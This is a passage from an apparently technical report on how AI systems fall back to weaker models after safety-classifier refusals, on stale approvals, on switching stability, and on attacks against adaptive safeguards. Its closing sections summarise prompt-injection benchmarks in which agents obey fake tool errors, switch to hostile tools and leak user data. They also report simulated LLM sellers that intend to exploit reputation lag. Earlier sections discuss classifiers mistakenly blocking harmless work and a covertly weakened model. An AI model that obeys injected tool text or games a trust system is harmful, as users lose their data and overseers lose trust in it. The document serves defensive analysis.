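| Outage | Similar ability, and no dependence on the failed service | The backup fails for the same reason |
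| Cost or difficulty | Just enough ability for the step | A hard step goes to a weak model |
| Safety classifier | Less ability in the flagged area, and as much as possible elsewhere | A harmless request gets a weaker answer |

On 20 July, an outside provider began returning errors for GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the models in GitHub's coding assistant (GitHub, 2026). GitHub automatically rerouted traffic and advised users to choose a different model until the provider had fixed the fault.

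A router can save money by estimating how difficult each request is and picking a model accordingly. Another design tries a small model first and moves to a large one if the answer fails a check. Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per request, the large one costs 10 cents, and 30% of the small model's answers fail the check. The average cost is then 4 cents per request. But if a wrong answer passes the check, the request never reaches the large model. Like false blocks, routing errors add up over a long task. If a router has an independent 5% chance of sending each hard step to the small model, it has about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 hard steps.

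After a safety refusal, the replacement model has to be weaker in the flagged area. Software that treated the refusal as an outage might send the request to an equally capable rival model, and software that treated it as a sign of difficulty would choose a stronger one. Either model could then give the help that the safety classifier is meant to block. The right replacement also depends on the subject. In Anthropic's apps, flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

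### A flagged request, step by step

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it was the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the general public. Its classifiers screen what people ask the model to write, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reviews an agent's actions.

Suppose an agent running on Fable 5 is repairing a company's payroll website. It finds a weakness in the login page and starts writing code to demonstrate it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens when a developer has switched on automatic fallback in the API, the interface through which software calls the model:

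1. A classifier flags the request, and the API records a refusal in the category "cyber". The other named categories cover biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms.
2. The API sends the same request to the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. The developer can instead name up to three replacements from a permitted list. If the category has no recommended model, as with attempts to extract reasoning, the refusal stands.
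3. The response gives the name of the model that answered. It also contains a marker with the names of both models and the refusal category, and a usage record lists every attempt.
4. For about an hour, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the replacement. This avoids paying for a refusal on every turn, but the API may try Fable 5 again at any time.

The marker appears only on the turn where a model declined. If the replacement model answers the next nine turns directly, an application that looks only for markers will count one switched turn instead of ten. The model name and the usage record are still correct on all ten.

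The API moves a request to another model only when a safety classifier refuses it. If Fable 5 is overloaded or its server fails, the API returns the error, and the developer has to arrange a backup separately. If the replacement model is overloaded, the API skips the fallback, returns the original refusal and suggests a model to retry directly. Because the system fails closed, users can get more refusals at busy times even when they ask the same things as before.

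Developers can easily miss those refusals because the API returns them as successful responses, so monitoring that counts server errors won't detect them. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the gap between them grows.

### What gets lost in the middle of an answer

A classifier can also stop a model partway through an answer. If the application is streaming, meaning that it displays text as the model produces it, the replacement continues from the partial answer. It doesn't receive everything the first model produced:

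| Produced before the switch | Does the replacement continue from it? | Should the application send it on the next turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning | No | No |
| A tool call for the developer's software to run | No | No |
| A tool call that Anthropic's servers ran | No | Only with its result |

Without streaming, the replacement starts the answer again and receives none of the partial output.

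Reasoning from earlier turns can disappear too, because many Claude models can't read each other's stored reasoning. For example, only Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, can read reasoning stored by Fable 5.1, and the API drops it for any other model.

Moving a request to another model may cause a chatbot to do little more than repeat itself, but an agent can lose information it needs to act safely. Suppose a payroll agent worked out in its reasoning that the test database shares a password with the live one, so it must not run the login test there. If it never wrote this in its visible text or in a file, the replacement model has no record of it and may run the test. The switch would not remove an obligation that the harness enforces or a warning in the project's notes.

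A dropped tool call can also mislead the replacement model. The first model may have written "I'll restart the login service now" and begun the call before the classifier stopped it. The replacement receives the sentence but not the call, so it could assume that the restart has happened. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that software can't read a cut-off call either. A harness should therefore wait for the whole response before running any tool. Otherwise it might run a complete call that is then dropped from the conversation, and the replacement could repeat the action.

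Bricken and colleagues explain that when several agents share a task, only the one that received the refusal changes model, so the payroll agent's helpers would continue on Fable 5. Each helper's requests need their own fallback setting, as do new requests built by retry buttons and error handlers. If a developer forgets one of these settings, a flagged request that needed it is refused instead of being moved to another model.

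### What Fable 5's users could not see

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the launch post, it said Opus 4.8 would answer requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model). It also promised to tell users each time this happened.

A fourth safeguard, which covered requests to help develop frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, worked differently. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately limited the model's effectiveness without telling the user, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic disclosed this safeguard only in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

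News accounts differ on how the safeguard worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes it as a silent switch to a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) supports Goldman's version, because its changelog lists fallback to an Opus model as new behaviour that the company introduced when it revised the safeguard. A log could still contain the replacement's name after a silent switch, but if Fable 5 gave a weakened answer itself, the log would correctly name Fable 5 and not show that the answer had been weakened.

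Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects) that the announced filters could be frustrating but were consistent. He called the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

The day after launch, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week. API requests would return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. On 12 June it suspended everyone's access to Fable 5 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July.

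*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and cause fewer false alarms. Hiding it has a real advantage, since every visible refusal helps an attacker learn which wording gets through. But users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, and nobody outside Anthropic could check the 0.03% figure. A researcher might also abandon a good idea because Fable 5 had given a deliberately poor answer about it.

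### How often do the classifiers trigger?

At launch, Anthropic reported that the visible safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The 0.03% figure for the hidden safeguard was a share of traffic, so the two can't be compared.

Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened the classifiers. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked a reported bypass in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure.

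Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests, including ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. On 7 August it introduced a retrained, less strict version, which sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to another model in Anthropic's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic doesn't report how many of the remaining fallbacks were mistakes, or how many harmful requests the new version misses. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

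Anthropic normally charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these included biology and the development of competing AI models but not cybersecurity, which suggests that mistaken refusals were still more common in cybersecurity than in those categories. Anthropic reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they still triggered more readily than Opus 5's.

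### OpenAI's rerouting and identity checks

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number.

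OpenAI applied many of these checks to accounts rather than single requests. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of a user's requests, including those unrelated to security. OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals verify their identity and companies apply for their teams. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from an engineer who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to break into it. The wording doesn't show which, so OpenAI also considers who is asking. Identity is useful evidence about a person's purpose but weaker evidence about what their agent will do next, because a verified engineer's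 agent can still misunderstand its task.

Some users complained that ordinary programming had triggered the checks. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* found dozens of such reports in the public code repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These reports show that false positives occurred, but the rate can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many harmless requests went through normally.

OpenAI's notices also lagged behind the rerouting. At first they appeared only in a test version of the Codex command-line tool, and other versions were due to get them within days. On 12 February, a user noticed that the agent had become slower and turned on detailed logging. The log, posted in *Ask HN* (2026), showed GPT-5.2 completing a response. One log can't establish why the switch happened, but the record of which model answered let the user detect it.

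OpenAI's later approach relies less on automatic substitution. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes an additional check that runs while the user waits. If the response passes, it continues on the same model. Otherwise, the user is told that the content can't be shown. Users who don't want to wait can retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable, and OpenAI says the check never switches models silently. The account-level measures are now milder, but after many risky requests, the extra checks can temporarily apply to everything a user asks the two larger GPT-5.6 models.

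The consequences can be more severe for developers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers using the API can temporarily lose access to the model if suspicious traffic exceeds certain thresholds. If a developer sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned. Otherwise, one customer's behaviour could stop every agent in the developer's organisation.

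Trusted Access approval is now specific to a person or service, project, model and product, and more specialised models need separate approval. OpenAI stresses that this approval doesn't define what an agent may do with its tools. Developers still have to review sensitive cybersecurity actions before they run, and OpenAI tells them to block those actions if the review is unavailable.

### What tests of switched models show

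Independent testers had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results.

In tests by Vals AI, a testing company, fallback raised Fable 5's scores substantially in the flagged subjects but hardly at all elsewhere. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. On the company's overall index, the two scores differed by only 0.22 points (75.14% vs. 74.92%).

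Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, comes closer to measuring the effect of switching models partway through a task. Fable 5's safeguards flagged about 35% of the tasks.

| Model that did the work | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 throughout | 22.8% |
| Opus 4.8 for some or all of the task, after a flag | 17.6% |
| Both groups combined | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8, tested separately | 15.8% |

The flagged tasks were a different set, mostly in science, and may have been harder, so the 5.2-point gap between the first two rows doesn't measure the effect of switching. A fair test would require running the same tasks with and without a switch. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because if 35% of tasks had switched, the combined pass rate would be about 21%, not 22.0%.

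Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 is closer to a fair test, since they are the same model with different safeguards. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. By this comparison, the stricter safeguards lower the score by about five points on these tasks, but the results don't show how much of that loss comes from refusals, weaker answers or context lost in a handoff.

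None of these tests measured how often an agent repeats work or forgets a warning after a switch. They also didn't cover routers that choose a model by cost or difficulty, so they don't show how often those routers choose the wrong one.

### Fall back or pause?

The main argument for fallback is that a weaker answer is usually more useful than none. Anthropic calls it "a far better experience than an outright refusal", and the GPQA scores support this for questions with a single answer. Fallback also means an agent can continue a long task if one harmless sentence triggers a classifier when most of the work is done. The user may not have written that sentence, because Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results.

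A user who doesn't notice the switch may rely on the weaker model as if nothing had changed. Anthropic's apps now announce each switch and label the answer, which is enough for someone reading the conversation but doesn't help much when someone returns an hour later to finished work. In the apps, the replacement also stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. An agent's final report should therefore use the usage record to list which steps each model carried out.

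Testing and accountability are also harder when two models work on the same task. If a company tested its payroll agent only on Fable 5, those tests don't show how Opus 4.8 will handle the same tools halfway through a repair. The company can name Opus 4.8 as the fallback in advance and test the agent on it, including by switching models partway through a task. If the company uses Anthropic's default setting instead, the recommended model can change even when the company's software doesn't.

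A replacement model can also be unsuitable even when it works as intended. A model that is weaker at cybersecurity may be a safe choice for explaining a login fault but a poor one for repairing it. Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching in its apps, so that a flagged conversation pauses until they edit the message or choose another model. Pausing makes more sense when the next step is hard to undo or needs an ability the replacement lacks. Continuing on the weaker model is usually better for reading and drafting, where somebody can check the result before using it.

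## How long does an approval stay valid, and what keeps the switching stable?

Reviewing an action takes time, and the situation can change before the agent acts on the verdict. Suppose a model judge approves a $400 payment at 10:00, when the account holds $500. Another payment takes out $200 at 10:01, so the agent overdraws the account when it sends the $400 at 10:02. The approval was correct when the judge gave it, and nobody had attacked the system. In computer security, this is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Verdict staleness means that an approval has stopped being valid between the check and the action.

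How long an approval stays valid depends on how fast the relevant facts change. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) contrasts stock prices, which an agent may need to fetch again within seconds, with the list of UN members, which can stay valid for a year. A single expiry time for all approvals would be too long for stock prices and needlessly short for the UN list.

One remedy is to check again just before acting. *Mind the Gap* (2025) has a language model rewrite the user's request to tell the agent to confirm the current state immediately before each action. The agent can ignore that instruction, whereas ARGUS itself repeats the check before every sensitive action. Repeating a check helps only if the check is quick. If a model judge takes two minutes, its second verdict is also based on information that is two minutes old when the agent acts.

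### Verdicts that change within eight steps

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often verdicts go stale in five simulated systems that adjust themselves: a network of small connected devices, a tool that tunes a cloud simulator, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults, a vision system that switches between object detectors, and a job dispatcher. Each system had a numerical limit, such as at most 10% packet loss in the device network.

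The researchers recorded each system's behaviour and applied a fixed rule to every proposed action twice. They applied it first in the state where the controller proposed the action, then in a later recorded state. Their main comparison used a delay of eight steps, which is the delay a two-second review would cause in a system that acts every quarter of a second. The length of a step varies across the five systems.

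After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases for the job dispatcher and 48.4% for the device network, with the other systems in between. These figures include refusals that would later have become approvals, which are missed opportunities but do no damage. Of the approvals that were correct when issued, 3.4% to 24.7% were no longer valid.

A faster judge would help the marketplace more than the device network or the cloud tool. In the marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the other two, it was already close to 48% after one step, so cutting the delay from eight steps to one would have changed little.

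### Estimating when an approval expires

Shraga and colleagues propose the Freshness-Bounded Shield, a small piece of code that estimates how many steps an approval will last:

horizon = distance from the safety limit / recent volatility

Volatility is a running average of how far the value moves per step. At each step, the latest movement counts for 10% of the new average and the old average for 90%. Suppose the limit on packet loss is 0.10, the current value is 0.06 and the volatility is 0.01. The distance to the limit is 0.04, so at 0.01 per step the horizon is four steps. If the action will take effect eight steps after the system measured the packet loss, the shield rejects the approval and applies a fallback. With a volatility of 0.004, the horizon would be ten steps and the action could go ahead.

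An approval's age is counted from the time of the observation, not from the judge's answer, because the facts start to age as soon as the system records them. The shield also sets a minimum volatility and a maximum horizon. Otherwise, a value that happened to stay still for a while would produce an approval that never expired.

The horizon is a heuristic because the shield has no figure for the largest possible change in packet loss per step and uses the recent average instead. If packet loss could never change by more than 0.01 per step, it couldn't exceed the limit within four steps. But a sudden rise of 0.05 would cross the limit in one step, while raising the average only from 0.01 to 0.014.

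The table gives the share of initially correct approvals that had expired after eight steps, under four rules for accepting them:

| Rule | Device network | Cloud tool | Marketplace | Object detection | Job dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freshness check | 24.0% | 24.7% | 13.8% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Volatility only | 23.9% | 24.0% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Distance only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
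| Full shield | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 0.6% |

The distance-only rule has the lowest rates, but a rule can get a low rate by rejecting nearly everything. Shraga and colleagues checked for this over-blocking only in the device network, using a performance score where higher is better. The score was −960 both with the full shield and with no freshness check. It fell to −1,050 with the distance-only rule and to −1,200 with a fixed expiry time. In that network, the shield therefore prevented expired approvals without lowering the score, but nobody knows whether the same is true of the other four systems.

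The shield also hasn't been fully tested with a language model as the judge. In the experiments above, the fixed rule issued the approvals, so they were all correct at first. The researchers separately examined approvals from four language models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, in the device network. Depending on the model, 11.5% to 36.8% of approvals were invalid eight steps later, but some of those may have been wrong from the start.

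An agent could use the shield for an account balance or a request quota, because the system can measure how close each is to its limit. The shield is less suitable for permission to upload a report, which a manager can withdraw at any moment without any measurable change beforehand, so the system has to check with the authorisation service again. In either case, Shraga and colleagues recommend storing with each approval the action and situation that the judge checked, the time of the observation, a rule for expiry or rechecking, and a fallback.

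The fallback needs its own justification, as the simple controller does in Simplex. Holding a payment is safe if the payment can wait until tomorrow, but not if the delay would get somebody's electricity cut off.

### Alternating around a threshold

When a value stays close to a limit, a system can switch into its fallback and out again every few steps. *Eureka* (2026), a design for agents that do scientific research, notes that small estimation errors are enough to cause this if the same threshold controls both entry and exit. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold to enter a mode and another to leave it. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) combines hysteresis with a minimum time in the chosen mode, unless something overrides it.

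In the invented series below, a system scores the risk of an agent's situation at each step, then applies normal (N) or strict (S) checks under one of three rules. The first rule applies strict checks whenever the score is at least 0.50. The second starts strict checks at the same threshold but ends them only when the score falls below 0.40. The third adds a requirement that strict checks last at least four steps.

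| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.42 | |
| One threshold | N | S | N | S | N | S | N | N | N | N | 6 |
| Two thresholds | N | S | S | S | N | S | S | N | N | N | 4 |
| Two thresholds and minimum stay | N | S | S | S | S | S | S | N | N | N | 2 |

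The second threshold prevents the switch at step 3, where the score has barely changed. The minimum stay prevents the switch at step 5, where the score dips for a single step. The drawback is that the system runs strict checks for six steps instead of three. The minimum stay should apply only to strict mode, because a system that also had to stay in normal mode for four steps could encounter a dangerous action before it was allowed to tighten its checks.

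### Advice in a prompt did not prevent alternation

A language model may not follow a rule of this kind if the rule appears only in its prompt. In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) let 15 open models control a load balancer, the software that divides incoming requests among servers. About a third of the servers failed 5% of their requests throughout each ten-minute run. Every ten seconds, the model could take a server out of service, bring it back or change its share of the traffic.

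In 149 of 224 runs, the model removed every faulty server at some point and never removed a healthy one. In 83 of those runs (55.7%), at least one faulty server was back in service by the last step. In 80.4% of all runs, at least one server went in and out of service repeatedly. Letting the models reason before they acted raised the average number of reversals from 6.07 to 8.64 per run, although more of those runs ended with the right servers removed.

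The prompt included an instruction to restore a server gradually once its error rate had stayed at zero for several intervals, which may have caused some of the alternation. A server that is out of service gets no new requests, so it produces no errors and appears to have recovered. An agent's safeguards can be misleading in the same way, because strict checks that block risky actions also prevent the failures that led to those checks. The system needs separate evidence of recovery, such as the results of a few harmless test requests, because two thresholds on the error rate can't solve this problem.

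Code outside the model let it remove only one server per step and capped each change in traffic. These limits kept individual mistakes small but didn't prevent reversals. Most models above a certain size still cut user-visible errors by about 88%. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, so more capable models might switch back and forth less.

### How often can a system switch safely?

Switching too often can make a system unstable even if it would be stable in either mode alone. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, prove a limit on the rate of switching. Their proof follows a quantity that measures how far the system is from its target. Between switches this quantity shrinks at a rate of at least *γ*, and each switch can multiply it by at most *ν*. The system settles if the shrinking outweighs the jumps, which is certain when the average time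 between switches, *τ*, satisfies

*τ* > ln *ν* / *γ*

In the simulation, *ν* is 2.2 and *γ* is 0.609 per second, so the system should switch no more than once every 1.3 seconds on average. The simulated system became unstable near that limit.

Delay tightens the limit on switching because the controller responds to old information. In the proof, *γ* falls as the delay grows, by 2.5 per second of delay in this simulation. A delay of 0.1 seconds lowers *γ* to 0.359 and raises the minimum average time between switches to 2.2 seconds. Beyond a delay of about 0.24 seconds, the theorem gives no guarantee, however rarely the system switches. A slow check therefore makes approvals older and reduces how often the system can safely change modes.

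Eslami and Yu also prove that separate thresholds guarantee a minimum time between switches, equal to the gap between the thresholds divided by the fastest rate at which the score can change. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.40 and a score that moves by at most 0.02 per step, that time is five steps. The risk score in the table fell by 0.15 in a single step, so the gap alone did not guarantee a useful minimum there. A model judge's score can also jump this much from one answer to the next, so it makes sense to enforce a minimum time between switches in code.

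These proofs cover systems that follow known equations with known bounds, and the simulations used systems with only two main variables. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the bounds may be hard to verify for a language model. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses a related theorem to estimate that switches in its own design should be at least about 12 seconds apart on average, but notes that no one has shown that the theorem's assumptions hold for an agent. The mathematics explains why fast switching is risky, but developers will have to find a suitable minimum time between switches by testing.

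### Two controllers that undo each other's changes

Separate thresholds can steady one controller, but a second controller may still reverse its changes. Suppose one controller tightens an agent's checks when errors rise, and another relaxes them when too many actions are waiting for review. Stricter checks lengthen the queue, so the second controller relaxes them. Errors then rise, and the first controller tightens the checks again. Both controllers are responding to real changes, so better measurements wouldn't stop the cycle.

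*From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) describes this risk in the services that run language models. One controller chooses a server for each request, while another adds and removes servers. A new server has no stored results from earlier requests, which changes where the first controller should send later requests. If the two controllers work independently, the service can oscillate.

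Controllers can also amplify a fault, as retries in several layers do. *A Survey of Timing Variability in Microservice-Based Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) describes a case in which recovery from one failed machine created extra network traffic, which the system treated as a sign that more machines were failing.

One solution is to make linked changes together. *Taming the Chaos* (2025) uses a single signal to set the size of two interdependent groups of servers and keep them in a fixed ratio. For the agent, a simpler solution would be to let only the first controller change the checks. The second could still shorten the queue by slowing the agent down or postponing low-risk work, without weakening a safeguard.

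Testing each controller separately doesn't establish that the whole system is stable. In Eslami and Yu's analysis, adaptation, delay and switching all use up the same margin of stability. If different agents control them, no single agent can in general confirm that the total stays within it.

### GuardrailLoop: fixing what may not adapt

A controller that can change its own goal or budget can appear to improve just by making its task easier. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (Ma and Wu, 2026) introduces GuardrailLoop, a system built to test a division between what people fix in advance and what the controller may adjust. In the paper's simulation, the controller manages the training of a shirt-folding robot.

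People set the goal, the permitted tasks, the budget, the final evaluation and the conditions for release. The system stores a digital fingerprint of this policy and checks it before every stage. The controller may select changes, such as more practice on tasks that went badly, from a fixed catalogue. Ordinary code, not the controller, sets the size of each change within a permitted range.

The budget has to hold at every entry in the system's log, including entries for unfinished work. Before it continues training, the system therefore reserves the cost of the evaluation and calculates how many more steps it can afford:

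steps = (budget − cost so far − evaluation) / cost per step, rounded down

If the system has used 12 of its 20 GPU-hours and the evaluation needs 0.2, it has room for seven more steps at 1 GPU-hour each. If it crashes and restarts on more processors with longer steps that use 4 GPU-hours each, it has room for only one. Ma and Wu show that this rule keeps usage within the budget as long as the log records every charge and no other work runs at the same time. All 40 simulated runs that restarted with different resources stayed within their budgets.

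Ma and Wu also caused 240 crashes at chosen points. The system recovered the correct final result every time, but in 30 cases it repeated a call to its planner. The repeated calls did no harm because the planner was a fixed table of rules that always gave the same answer. A language model might return a different plan the second time, and the same risk arises when an agent restores a checkpoint.

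The evidence that GuardrailLoop protects its policy comes only from tests. It rejected all 176 forbidden or invalid outputs that the researchers fed to it, and it stopped in all 70 cases where they had corrupted a stored file or log entry. An attacker who could rewrite the whole log and recalculate its fingerprints would get past these checks. In the simulation, all 50 runs in which the controller could use the catalogue between training rounds reached their goal, and none did without it. But Ma and Wu had calibrated the simulator so that the catalogue's changes could be enough to reach the goal.

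### Stored plans, verified before each run

Designers can allow more adaptation if the system verifies each new plan before using it. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026), language models write short lists of rules that a system can store and reuse. In one test, a robot must visit three places on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move works 70% of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other.

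Before each run on a new map, the system chooses a list as follows:

1. A program called PRISM calculates the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement with the current list. If all of them are high enough, the system keeps that list.
2. Otherwise, PRISM checks the other stored lists, and the system switches to the best one if it passes.
3. If none passes, a language model writes new lists, using PRISM's reports of where earlier attempts failed.
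4. If the new list also fails, the system postpones the run. For some tasks, it can instead have PRISM calculate a plan for that map alone.

In one example, the robot had to reach the second place before the third with a probability of at least 0.8. The current list's worst case was 0.793, so the system rejected it. A newly written list reached 0.822 and passed.

Claude Haiku 5.5's lists passed on about 90% of new grid maps, compared with at most 77% for controllers the researchers trained by other methods. The system doesn't use a list that fails, so the remaining 10% isn't an accident rate. PRISM's feedback and later repairs mattered, since the model's first attempts passed on only 76.2% of randomly generated maps and 43.1% of maps with a set layout. No list passed on long games of Pac-Man.

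Reuse also saves time. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing a new one took about 13 minutes. In randomly chosen sequences of maps, stored lists were enough for about 95% of runs.

A list that passes is mathematically guaranteed to meet the requirements, but only for the map and slip probabilities in the model, which Arya and colleagues assume is exact. If the real floor is more slippery, the calculated 0.822 no longer applies. Even when the guarantee holds, the requirements allow the robot to hit the moving obstacle in up to 30% of runs on each leg of its route.

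The system verifies a list only before a run begins, so this approval can become outdated too. If somebody spills water on the floor halfway through, the robot continues under a guarantee made for a dry floor. A monitor that counted slips during the run could detect the change and stop the robot until PRISM had checked the list against the new conditions.

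## Can an attacker turn adaptive safeguards against the system?

If a monitor stops a robot after too many slips, anyone who could send it false readings could stop the robot at will or keep it moving across a wet floor. Every adaptive safeguard has this weakness, because whoever can influence the signals it responds to can influence the safeguard. A false error message won't change the rule in a fixed gate, although that rule may itself be bad.

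| Signal | Who can influence it | What a false signal can cause | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | Whoever runs the tool or writes the content it returns | A switch to a hostile tool, or a harmful "repair" | Let the harness detect failures, and switch only to approved tools |
| Trust history | The agent or tool being scored | A harmful action that passes on a good record | Keep testing, and check risky actions whatever the record |
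| Classifier alarm | Anyone whose text the classifier reads | Harmless work stops | Limit what the classifier reads, and trace alarms to their source |
| Model judgement or confidence score | Anyone whose text the model reads | A wrong approval, or a needless call to an expensive model | Use code to check facts on record |
| Latency | Anyone who can overload or slow down a check | A timeout that skips the check or blocks the work | Budgets for each source, and failing closed for irreversible actions |

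An attacker often does not need access to the system, because a web page or tool that the agent uses can carry the false signal. An attacker can also exploit another agent's reputation. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack that places instructions in data from an agent with a low reputation. When a more trusted agent uses the data in its analysis, the instructions receive the trust given to that agent.

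### False errors and redirected calls

Because the model reads a tool's error messages, a hostile tool can report an error that never happened. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how agents respond by running altered copies of real tools through MCP. They then checked whether the attack had worked, for example by looking for changes to sensitive data.

In the False Error test, the tool returns a fake error and requires the agent to take an unrelated harmful action to get the result. In the Tool Transfer test, the tool returns a false message that another tool has replaced it. The second tool then requests information it doesn't need, and the attack succeeds if the agent provides it.

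| Model | False Error succeeded | Tool Transfer succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.31% | 75.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.02% | 42.50% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.86% | 8.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.90% | 87.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.25% | 76.25% |
| Average of all ten models | 39.21% | 53.75% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a false error, but in three quarters of the transfer tests it switched tools and disclosed information. Much of this vulnerability comes from how readily it discloses information. When a tool asked for unneeded information without any redirect, GPT-5 gave it in 98.75% of cases, compared with an average of 76.50% across the ten models.

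In both tests, the agent had only the altered tools for the job, so the rates apply to agents that have already connected to a hostile tool. When the genuine tool was also available, false errors succeeded in 14.62% or 30.38% of cases on average, depending on how the researchers labelled the altered copy. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and a brief search found no repeat of either test on 2026 models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

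In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied manipulated tool results more generally. They cut recorded tasks off partway, altered the latest tool result and let the agent continue. They ran 200 such cases with nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded.

| Aim of the manipulated result | Attack success across the nine models | GPT-4o's task completion without and with the attack |
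|---|---|---|
| Obtain the user's data | 77.8% to 98.8% | 75.5%, 73.1% |
| Replace the user's instructions | 9.5% to 51.2% | 78.2%, 49.4% |
| Change the agent's output | 7.2% to 37.0% | 76.6%, 69.6% |

The most successful attack barely affected GPT-4o's work. A system that relaxes its checks when tasks go well could therefore relax them while an agent is leaking data.

Both studies suggest that more capable models can be easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better, though GPT-5's resistance to false errors is a clear exception. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) tested 34 models and found that reasoning improved security, while model size made no consistent difference. Its benchmark uses new attacks collected from the public, because attacks designed for a particular defence tend to succeed more often than fixed test sets suggest.

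### Earning trust before abusing it

An attacker can also send honest signals until the system relaxes its safeguards. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) tested groups of four to eight agents, one of them hostile, that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. The system occasionally asked questions with known answers and gave more influence to agents that answered them well.

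Abedini and colleagues report that, with suitable settings, adjusting trust in this way limited the hostile agent's influence, even when the attacker adapted its strategy. But an agent that answers well early keeps its influence until the next test. Repeated testing requires more questions with known answers, which ordinary work seldom provides. An attacker who could recognise the test questions could keep answering those correctly.

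Language models may exploit a reputation system without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) examined simulated online sellers and found that they intended to exploit the early period, before buyers' monitoring had matured, in 43.4% of cases. They intended to exploit reputation lag, the delay before a seller's rating reflects its conduct, in 16.2% of cases. These figures come mainly from probing the models' intentions, so they don't measure how often buyers lost money.

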